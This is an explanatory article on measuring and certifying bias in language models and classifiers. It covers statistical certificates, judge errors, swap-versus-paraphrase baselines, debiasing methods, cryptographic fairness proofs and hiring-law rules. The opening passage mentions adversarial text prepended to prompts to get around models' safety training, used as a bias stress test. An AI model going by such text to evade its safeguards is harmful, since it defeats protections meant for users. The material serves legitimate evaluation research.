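In one group of tests, the model completes a sentence about a profession, once for a man and once for a woman. In another, it responds to prompts about stereotypes of black and white people. To create many variations, the researchers put randomly generated text in front of both prompts, some of it meaningless and some meant to get around the model's safety training.

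For each pair of prompts, LLMCert-B draws 50 variations and computes an exact binomial interval, known as a Clopper-Pearson interval. Suppose the detector finds no bias in any of the 50. The lower limit is the value of $p$ at which such a clean run would happen only 2.5% of the time:

$$p^{50} = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.025^{1/50} \approx 0.929$$

The certificate puts the probability of unbiased answers between 92.9% and 100%. With 45 unbiased results out of 50, the interval would be 78.2% to 96.7%.

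The large-sample formula from the section on statistical testing would fail here. With 50 clean results out of 50, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval would run from 100% to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found a milder version of this problem in simulated tests with 100 questions, where the formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

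Chaudhary and colleagues certified nine models. These are the average bounds for five of them:

| Model | Gender, meaningless text | Gender, adversarial text | Race, adversarial text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93–100% | 92–100% | 93–100% |
| GPT-4 | 92–100% | 80–96% | 93–100% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 92–100% | 60–83% | 73–93% |
| GPT-3.5 | 92–100% | 44–67% | 66–88% |
| Mistral 7B | 92–100% | 22–42% | 85–99% |

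The other four models, two sizes each of Llama 2 and Vicuna, had average lower bounds of at least 90% with the same adversarial text. All nine models are more than two years old, and the certificates don't apply to their successors.

Sampling adversarial texts from a distribution can reveal bias that a benchmark with one fixed text would miss. With a fixed text, 99.9% of GPT-4's answers to the gender prompts were unbiased, but when the researchers varied that text randomly, the average bounds fell to between 80% and 96%. However, some of the high scores come from models refusing to answer, which the detector counts as unbiased.

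A certificate based on 50 clean results still allows for bias in up to 7% of cases. Raising the lower bound on the probability of an unbiased response to 99.9% would take about 3,700 clean results. The researchers report that 50 results take one or two minutes, so 3,700 would take one to two and a half hours for each pair of prompts. A clean run also cannot show whether a rare fault exists. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that if the sample contains no harmful answer, the lower bound on the probability of harm is zero.

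The guarantee also covers only prompts drawn from $\Delta$. An employer that wants a model to write references would learn little from a guarantee about prompts that put odd text before sentences about professions. Chaudhary and colleagues advise developers to use prompts that are common in their own application, but that requires a new specification.

*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) provides a programming language for writing such specifications. The user describes possible prompts as a graph, in which nodes hold pieces of content and edges connect pieces that belong together. For references, the nodes might hold occupations, achievements and candidates' names. A Lumos program picks part of the graph at random and fills in a template. It then checks the model's answers and computes the interval.

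Lumos can express the LLMCert-B specifications, among others. The Lumos paper says earlier certification scripts were hard for policymakers to inspect because they mixed the definition of good behaviour with technical details. It argues that proofs from a network's internals don't scale to modern systems, and that sampling gives the strongest guarantee available in practice. A clear program makes it easier to see which prompts the certificate covers, but someone still has to decide whether those prompts resemble what real users write.

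### When the judge is wrong

The binomial interval accounts for unlucky samples but not for mistakes by the bias detector. To check the detector on the gender prompts, Chaudhary and colleagues asked three people to judge each of 490 pairs of answers and took the majority view. The detector agreed with the majority on 76% of pairs. When it reported bias, people agreed 93% of the time, but it found only half of the pairs that people considered biased.

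Errors of this size can make a certificate wrong. Suppose the detector flags 10 of 50 pairs, which gives an interval of 66% to 90% for unbiased answers. If 93% of the flags are correct, about 9.3 of the flagged pairs are biased. If the detector also misses half of all biased pairs, about 18.6 of the 50 are biased and 63% are unbiased, which is below the interval. Chaudhary and colleagues accept that the bounds would probably have been lower with a perfect detector.

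The detector for the race prompts has a different weakness. It reports bias if the model agrees with a stereotype about at least one group but not about all of them. If a model agrees or disagrees at random, with equal probability, the detector will report bias half the time with two groups and three-quarters of the time with three. When the researchers added a third group to one of the tests of Mistral 7B, the average bounds fell from 46–73% to 20–46%. They attribute part of this drop to the detector.

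Many evaluations now use another language model as the judge. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) found that such a judge differed from a human rater about as much as two human raters differed from each other. But people used a narrower range of scores, rating mild cases as more biased than the judge did and severe cases as slightly less biased. Such a judge can be good enough to compare models, but a fixed cut-off on its scale could pass answers that people would consider too biased.

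### What swapping a name or pronoun measures

Even with a perfect judge, we would not know why two answers differ. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) gave 919 medical exam questions, each describing a patient, to the model DeepSeek-R1. Changing the patient's gender altered the answer in 14.9% of cases. Rewording one sentence, without changing its meaning or the patient's gender, altered the answer in 14.1% of cases. The difference between the two rates was not statistically significant, so the first rate alone is not strong evidence of gender bias.

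Every swap also changes the wording, and wording affects language models' answers. Yang and colleagues therefore compare each swap with a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the text. Matching the share is important because more extensive paraphrases can alter more answers. On one question for a smaller model, the proportion of altered answers rose from 6% to 14% as the share of tokens changed by paraphrasing rose from 5% to 60%.

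They applied this comparison to an earlier study that had found medical models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. Only five of 120 tests were significant, all from adding expressive language, such as exclamations, to prompts for the smaller of two models. None of the gender changes had a significant effect. Repeatedly sampling the unchanged prompt was not a sufficient control. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 showed more change than this random variation could explain, but 12 of those 14 could not be distinguished from the effect of paraphrasing.

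The comparison can detect an effect when there is one. When the researchers asked "Is this patient male?", swapping gender changed the answer in 87% of cases for the smaller model and 96% for the larger one. They found a bias in Qwen3-32B when they gave it short biographies and asked whether each person was a professor or a nurse. Changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, which is enough to lower a 50% probability to 38%. But the two jobs' probabilities were rarely that close, so the swap changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than a paraphrase did, and counting changed answers alone would have made the bias look negligible.

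Changing a patient's sex in a prompt may alter a model's diagnosis no more often than paraphrasing the prompt does. This comparison tests whether the model is especially sensitive to gender, but the result might not reassure the patient. Under the strict form of individual fairness, each diagnosis that changes with the patient's sex is still a violation, unless the change comes from the model's random choice of tokens. If the changes favour men and women equally often, the remedy is a more stable model, but a model whose changes mostly favour men is also discriminating. A report should therefore give the total number of changes, their direction and the number that paraphrases produce.

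The 120 medical tests could still have missed a real effect of gender. They used only 100 patient descriptions, and a paraphrase may change the meaning slightly, which makes such an effect harder to detect. The most sensitive measures also require the model's probabilities for each possible answer. Commercial models often don't provide these probabilities, and they aren't meaningful for a long passage of text.

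The LLMCert-B results have no paraphrase baseline either. Its absence matters little when a model calls women incapable, as one did in those tests, but it matters more when the detector reacts to a small difference in tone that might also appear between two answers about the same person.

### Building models that ignore the swap

Developers can try to prevent such differences during training. Standard training includes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers, a separate reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that this made a small model more helpful but also widened the differences between demographic groups. One reason is that the reward model gave identical answers higher scores when the prompt mentioned a man or a white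 person. Another is that the usual training method compares answers only with other answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't detect when a woman gets worse advice than a man.

The researchers, most of them at Meta, built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender. They labelled each pair by whether the difference should affect the answer, and trained the model to answer consistently only on pairs where it should not. Their most successful method scores both sets of answers under the same prompt. Suppose the model's answers to a woman's question get an average reward of 5. The method takes the model's answers to a man who asks the same question, changes the gendered words and scores them under the woman's prompt. If they average 6, the woman is getting worse answers, and training adds a penalty of half the squared gap, $\tfrac{1}{2}(5-6)^2 = 0.5$. A fixed bonus for prompts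 about men would not affect this comparison, because both sets are scored under the woman's prompt.

All four methods tested slowed the growth of bias, but none prevented it. The starting model, trained on conversations that didn't mention people, had treated groups much more alike but was not very helpful. One method, which forced the model's next-token probabilities to match, did well on yes-or-no and multiple-choice tests but lagged behind on open-ended answers, where the model inserted short demographic phrases. A good score on a forced-choice test is therefore weak evidence about the letters or advice a model will write. The open-ended results are also uncertain, because other language models judged the answers.

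Another approach leaves the model as it is and changes how it picks tokens. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *COFT*, run the model on two copies of the prompt, one of which has words such as "she" or "Black" masked. At each step, the method blends the two sets of scores:

$$\hat{z} = (1-\lambda)\,z_{\text{original}} + \lambda\,z_{\text{masked}}$$

If a token scores 4 with the original prompt and 2 with the masked one, setting $\lambda$ to 0.5 gives it a blended score of 3. The method then normally allows only tokens that are likely enough in both the blended and masked versions. Across six models, it reduced standard measures of bias by 30% to 55% and increased computation by less than 11%.

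COFT comes with a limited mathematical guarantee. At each step, the correct next token is among the permitted ones with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. This holds on average, and only if new text resembles the text used to set the threshold. It does not hold for a whole answer. To keep the chance of any miss in a 100-token answer below 5%, the error rate per token would have to be 0.05% under a simple bound. The guarantee also doesn't rule out stereotypes. If the model tends to assume that a nurse is a woman even when the prompt's gendered words are masked, "she" can pass the filter.

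### The bias tests that developers publish

Developers usually report their own tests in a system card, a document about a model's abilities and risks. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 includes an evaluation of "first-person fairness", meaning fairness in how the chatbot treats the person using it. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* describes the original version, in which researchers looked for differences in answers associated with users' names. They covered two genders, four races and ethnicities, and 66 tasks, mainly in English. The method uses a language model to look for harmful stereotypes in the answers. Demir and colleagues object that the method applies the same standard to every task, without specifying where a difference would be justified.

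A system card from Anthropic lists the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering and a test of political even-handedness. The benchmark uses multiple-choice questions, some without enough information to answer, to test whether the model relies on stereotypes. It is therefore a forced-choice test and has the weakness that the Meta experiment exposed.

The even-handedness test is closer to a swap, but of political views instead of race or sex. It compares the depth and quality of a model's responses to opposing political positions. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) introduced an automated version and applied it to six models. Fortune (2025) reported scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

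These scores depend partly on the grader, which was a Claude model. Anthropic repeated the test on 250 prompts with GPT-5 as the grader, according to its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, and the results differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one response sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

These evaluations are audits of chosen prompts. They can reveal a problem or track changes between versions, but they aren't designed to prove anything about all prompts or to bound the probability of bias over a stated distribution of them. A developer could add a confidence interval, but it would apply to real use only if the prompts were a random sample of what users ask. *Lumos* says that Amazon already uses statistical certification in its evaluations, but not whether Amazon applies it to bias.

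## Can people outside the company rely on the result?

The bias figures in a system card come from the company that built the model. Outsiders need different data or access to check such figures, depending on the method. A statistical test requires a record of decisions and group membership, plus the true outcomes if the criterion is equal opportunity. A sampling-based verifier such as VeriFair runs the model on simulated people, so the auditor must be able to query it. A deductive verifier such as FairSquare or Fairify works from the model's rules or weights, which companies usually treat as trade secrets.

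### What each level of access costs

An auditor who can only send queries wants to send as few as possible. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, counted how many queries it takes at three levels of access. The auditor sees only a yes or no at the lowest level, the score between 0 and 1 behind that decision at the next, and the logit, the raw number that the model converts into that score, at the highest.

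Their method is a generalized likelihood ratio test. After each query, the auditor looks for the two selection rates that best explain the answers so far if the gap is above the tolerance $\delta$, and for the two that best explain them if it is not. She then compares how probable each explanation makes the data:

$$\Lambda_t = \ln \frac{\max_{\text{gap} > \delta} L_t}{\max_{\text{gap} \leq \delta} L_t}$$

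She reports a violation when the best explanation with a gap above the tolerance makes the data at least 16 times as probable as the best explanation within it. She reports compliance when the second explanation makes the data at least 4.75 times as probable as the first. Suppose the tolerance is 5 percentage points and the model has selected 75 of 125 people from group A and 50 of 125 from group B. The best explanation with a gap above the tolerance is that the selection rates are 60% and 40%, and the best one within it is that they are 52.5% and 47.5%. The first makes the data about 17 times as probable as the second, so she can stop and report a violation.

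The researchers audited neural networks that predict income, with sex as the protected attribute and a limit of 4,000 queries. These are average numbers of queries over 20 runs for one of the networks on each dataset:

| Data and criterion | True gap | Decisions only | Scores | Logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, demographic parity | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 |
| 1994 census, demographic parity | 17.2 points | 191 | 94 | 77 |
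| California, equal opportunity | 2.0 points | 2,711 | 1,060 | 3,329 (usually inconclusive) |
| 1994 census, equal opportunity | 7.5 points | 2,751 (usually inconclusive) | 2,757 (usually inconclusive) | 2,512 (usually inconclusive) |

More access helped with demographic parity but not consistently with equal opportunity. The distance between the true gap and the tolerance often mattered more than the level of access. With access to decisions alone, a 17-point gap took fewer than 200 queries to resolve, while a 7.5-point gap was usually still unresolved when the queries ran out.

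Stopping early also made the audit less reliable. For the California parity gap, a fixed test on 4,000 people gave the right answer in all 20 runs, while the sequential test gave it in 15 and was inconclusive in the other five. The sequential test takes its stopping points from a test of simpler hypotheses, so unlike a betting test, it doesn't guarantee an error rate. On another network, where the true gap was less than one point, it reported a violation in two of 20 runs.

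The audits with more access also measure something slightly different, because they compare average scores or logits instead of decisions. Suppose everyone in group A scores 0.55, while half of group B scores 0.2 and the other half 0.9. Both groups average 0.55, but a pass mark of 0.5 selects all of group A and only half of group B, a difference that an auditor who looked only at average scores would miss.

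### Choosing which queries to send

These audits drew people at random, but an auditor who knows what kind of model the company uses can often learn more from each query by choosing whom to ask about. Suppose an employer scores applicants from 1 to 1,000 and selects everyone above a secret pass mark, and the auditor knows how scores are distributed in each group. She asks whether an applicant with a score of 500 would be selected, then asks about 250 or 750 depending on the answer, and keeps halving the range. After 10 queries she knows the pass mark, and so the exact gap in selection rates. Random sampling could require about 19,000 people from each group to estimate the gap to within one percentage point.

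*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) generalises this idea. The auditor starts with a class of models known to contain the company's, such as all linear classifiers, and calculates the demographic parity gap for each candidate. Each time she queries the company's model, she rules out the candidates that give a different output. She stops when the largest and smallest remaining gaps differ by at most $2\varepsilon$ and reports the midpoint, which is off by no more than $\varepsilon$. She doesn't have to identify the company's model. If a thousand candidates remain and all have gaps between 9 and 11 points, an estimate of 10 is within one point of the true gap.

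At each step, she picks the query that leaves the least work if the less helpful answer comes back. Yan and Zhang prove that no other deterministic method can guarantee the same accuracy with fewer queries in the worst case. Finding the best query means looking ahead through every possible series of questions and answers, which is impractical for a large class, so they also offer a faster randomised method that needs only moderately more queries.

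Random sampling takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ queries. For linear classifiers with $d$ attributes, well-chosen queries can reduce this to the order of $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$ under favourable conditions. But the result depends on choosing the right class of models. If the employer in the example used a lower pass mark for group B, an auditor who assumed a common mark and asked only about group A would calculate the wrong gap. A random sample of decisions from both groups would not require that assumption.

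The auditor can also save effort by having the company do most of the evaluation. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) describes protocols in which the company evaluates a large sample and the auditor rechecks a small part of it. If the rate the company reports for the sample is wrong by 5 percentage points, at least 5% of its results must be wrong. Rechecking 60 randomly chosen results would then reveal an error about 95% of the time. Without the company's help, the auditor would need about 385 evaluations to estimate a rate near 50% to within 5 points.

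The auditor still has to collect the full sample of people, and Couteau and colleagues prove that she generally cannot avoid this when she relies on real data. The saving therefore matters most when judging an answer costs more than finding a person, for instance when only an expert can judge it. If the company's experts and the auditor's tend to disagree, the protocol works only when the discrepancy she wants to detect is more than twice their average disagreement.

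### Proving fairness without revealing the weights

Even after a careful audit, the company may be using a different model from the one the auditor checked. Cryptography can address this problem while keeping the model's weights secret. The company first publishes a *commitment*, a string of characters that reveals nothing about the weights. The company cannot later produce different weights that match this string. It then gives a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces others that a statement about the committed weights is true without revealing anything else about them.

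Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *FairProof*, use this to give each applicant a personal certificate. It states how far the applicant's other features could move, whatever the value of the protected attribute, without changing the decision. The system works as follows:

1. The company commits to the network's weights before anyone uses it.
2. An applicant submits a record. The company's software sets the protected attribute to each possible value in turn and measures the distance to the nearest point where the decision would change.
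3. The smallest of these distances becomes the certificate.
4. The company produces a zero-knowledge proof that it calculated the decision and the distances correctly from the committed weights.
5. The applicant's software checks the proof.

The second step relies on how these networks divide the possible inputs into regions and follow a single linear formula within each. The search starts in the applicant's region and crosses walls, nearest first, until it reaches one where the decision changes. To keep the proof short, it measures the distance to the flat surface that contains each wall, which is never greater than the distance to the wall. The certificate can therefore understate the true distance but not overstate it.

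The one-neuron model from the section on individual fairness hires people who score at least 3 in group A and at least 5 in group B. An applicant who scores 7 is 4 points from the first cut-off and 2 from the second, so the certificate is 2. The published algorithm has no step that compares decisions across groups, which matters for an applicant who scores 4. She is one point from either cut-off, so the smallest distance is 1, but the model hires her in group A and rejects her in group B. An implementation needs to add this comparison, along with a proof of the result.

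The networks in the experiments had only six to ten hidden neurons. On German credit data, each certificate took an average of 1.17 minutes to produce and occupied 43.5 kilobytes, and checking it took seconds. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so the method quickly becomes impractical as networks get larger.

Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, prove group fairness instead. The company commits to its model and a dataset, then proves that the gap on that dataset is below a public limit. When a customer later asks for a decision, the company signs its answer, and the customer sends the auditor a cryptographic fingerprint of the question and answer. This takes about a quarter of a second. In a later audit, the company proves that the gap across all its answers is below the limit. It also proves, for a random sample from each group, that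 the answers came from the committed model and match the fingerprints. If the gap it reports differs by $\varepsilon$ from the one that the committed model would have produced, the audit detects this with probability at least

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right)^{\nu}$$

where $\nu$ is the number of answers checked in each group. With 3,800 per group, the chance of missing a discrepancy of one percentage point is about five in a billion. For a quarter of a point it is just under 1%.

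For logistic regression, the first proof took 10 to 157 seconds and the audit about 83 minutes on a laptop. Larger networks take far longer. For one with 42.5 million parameters, Franzese and colleagues estimate 9.7 seconds per customer query, or months for a million queries. Their system assumes that customers report their details truthfully and that the auditor, the company and the customers do not collude. It sets a separate cut-off for each group to reduce the gap between groups, so a model it certifies can fail the attribute swap. A US employer could not legally adjust employment-test scores this way by race or sex.

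### Larger models, weaker statements

Later systems handle much larger networks, but so far they do this by proving something less useful about fairness. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *FairZK*, took 343 seconds to produce a proof for a network with 47 million parameters. They avoid running the model on any data. Instead, they calculate an upper limit on the gap from the weights and two sets of summary statistics, which could come from a census. For logistic regression, the limit is

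$$0.25\,\Big|\sum_i w_i\,\delta_i\Big| + 0.5\sum_i |w_i|\,\Delta_i$$

where $w_i$ is the weight on feature $i$, $\delta_i$ is the difference between the two groups' averages, and $\Delta_i$ is the furthest that anyone is from their own group's average.

Suppose a model has one feature with a weight of 2, the group averages differ by 0.1, and everyone is within 1 of their group's average. The limit is then $0.05 + 1 = 1.05$. A gap between two rates cannot exceed 1, so this limit rules out nothing. The limits Zhang and colleagues report are also all too high to rule anything out, ranging from 1.17 to 11.74 for logistic regression and from about 10 to over 2,000 for neural networks.

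They suggest using the limit as a score for comparing models with the same structure. But on census data, two such networks had similar scores, 57.0 and 54.8, and very different actual gaps, 9.5 points and 0.7 points. A regulator could trust that the company had calculated the score correctly and still learn little about the gap.

*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) introduced PANDA in August. It produced proofs for networks with 2.9 million parameters in four to six minutes, but those proofs concern robustness to small changes in one input. The only fairness benchmark, a FairProof network with ten hidden neurons, took 35 seconds in a single test. The researchers timed versions of the protocols that don't hide the weights, and expect hiding them to add only a small constant factor.

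Yadav and colleagues showed that repeating a robustness proof for each value of the protected attribute gives most of a fairness certificate, so PANDA may well extend to fairness for larger networks. But PANDA's proofs apply to a version of the network with rounded numbers. Zhong and colleagues tested the effect of rounding by experiment but have not proved that the results also hold for the original network.

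A commitment to the weights also doesn't cover the software around the model, such as the step that fills in blank answers, unless the company commits to that too. The company can still choose a lenient specification, and a zero-knowledge proof would confirm that the model meets it.

### What New York City asks employers to publish

New York City's Local Law 144 is the clearest example of a rule that requires measured rates. Employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion must commission an independent bias audit every year, post the results and notify candidates, as DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains. The city's rules require an *impact ratio*, the ratio used in the four-fifths rule, for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two. For tools that give scores, the auditor calculates the ratio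 from the share of each group that scores above the median.

The city sets no minimum, so the employer in the first section could publish its ratio of 0.4 and continue to use the model.

A formal certificate would not satisfy the law by itself. The law requires an independent auditor and the ratios themselves, calculated from records of the tool's use or from test data. Neither a proof over a population model nor a proof that the tool ignores sex would provide those ratios. A proof like OATH's comes closer because it counts decisions about real people, but it shows only that a gap is below a limit, not what the ratios are.

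Compliance and enforcement have both been poor. The New York State Comptroller audited the city agency responsible and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, where the agency had found one. The agency had particular trouble when employers had neither disclosed that they used AI nor posted an audit, according to a statement republished by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). An outsider who finds no audit on an employer's website can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law or doesn't use a tool the law covers.

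### What the EU and the standards bodies ask for

The EU AI Act mainly requires a documented process. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also take suitable measures to detect, prevent and reduce these biases. Their technical documentation must describe how they measured potentially discriminatory effects, but the Act sets no formula or threshold, and European courts have also avoided setting one.

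These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026) identifies the amendment as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms the 2027 date. The amendment also widens the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This should help companies that could not measure group rates because they lacked data on group membership.

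A formal certificate could go into the technical documentation as evidence about the finished model. It could not replace examining the data, because a model can satisfy a specification exactly even if its training records are biased.

The international standards also concentrate on process. ISO/IEC TR 24027, a technical report from 2021, describes sources of bias and ways to measure it, including demographic parity and equalized odds. It sets no requirements, so a company cannot be certified against it. ISO/IEC TS 12791, from 2024, covers how to treat unwanted bias throughout the development of classification and regression models. A proof could support one part of that work. Companies can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, but the certificate covers how an organisation manages its AI systems. A proof about a particular model is neither necessary nor sufficient to get one.

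CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies, have been drafting a standard on managing bias, prEN 18283, to support the AI Act. Once the European Commission lists such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that systems conforming to the standard meet the legal requirements it covers. A mathematical proof of fairness does not by itself create that presumption.
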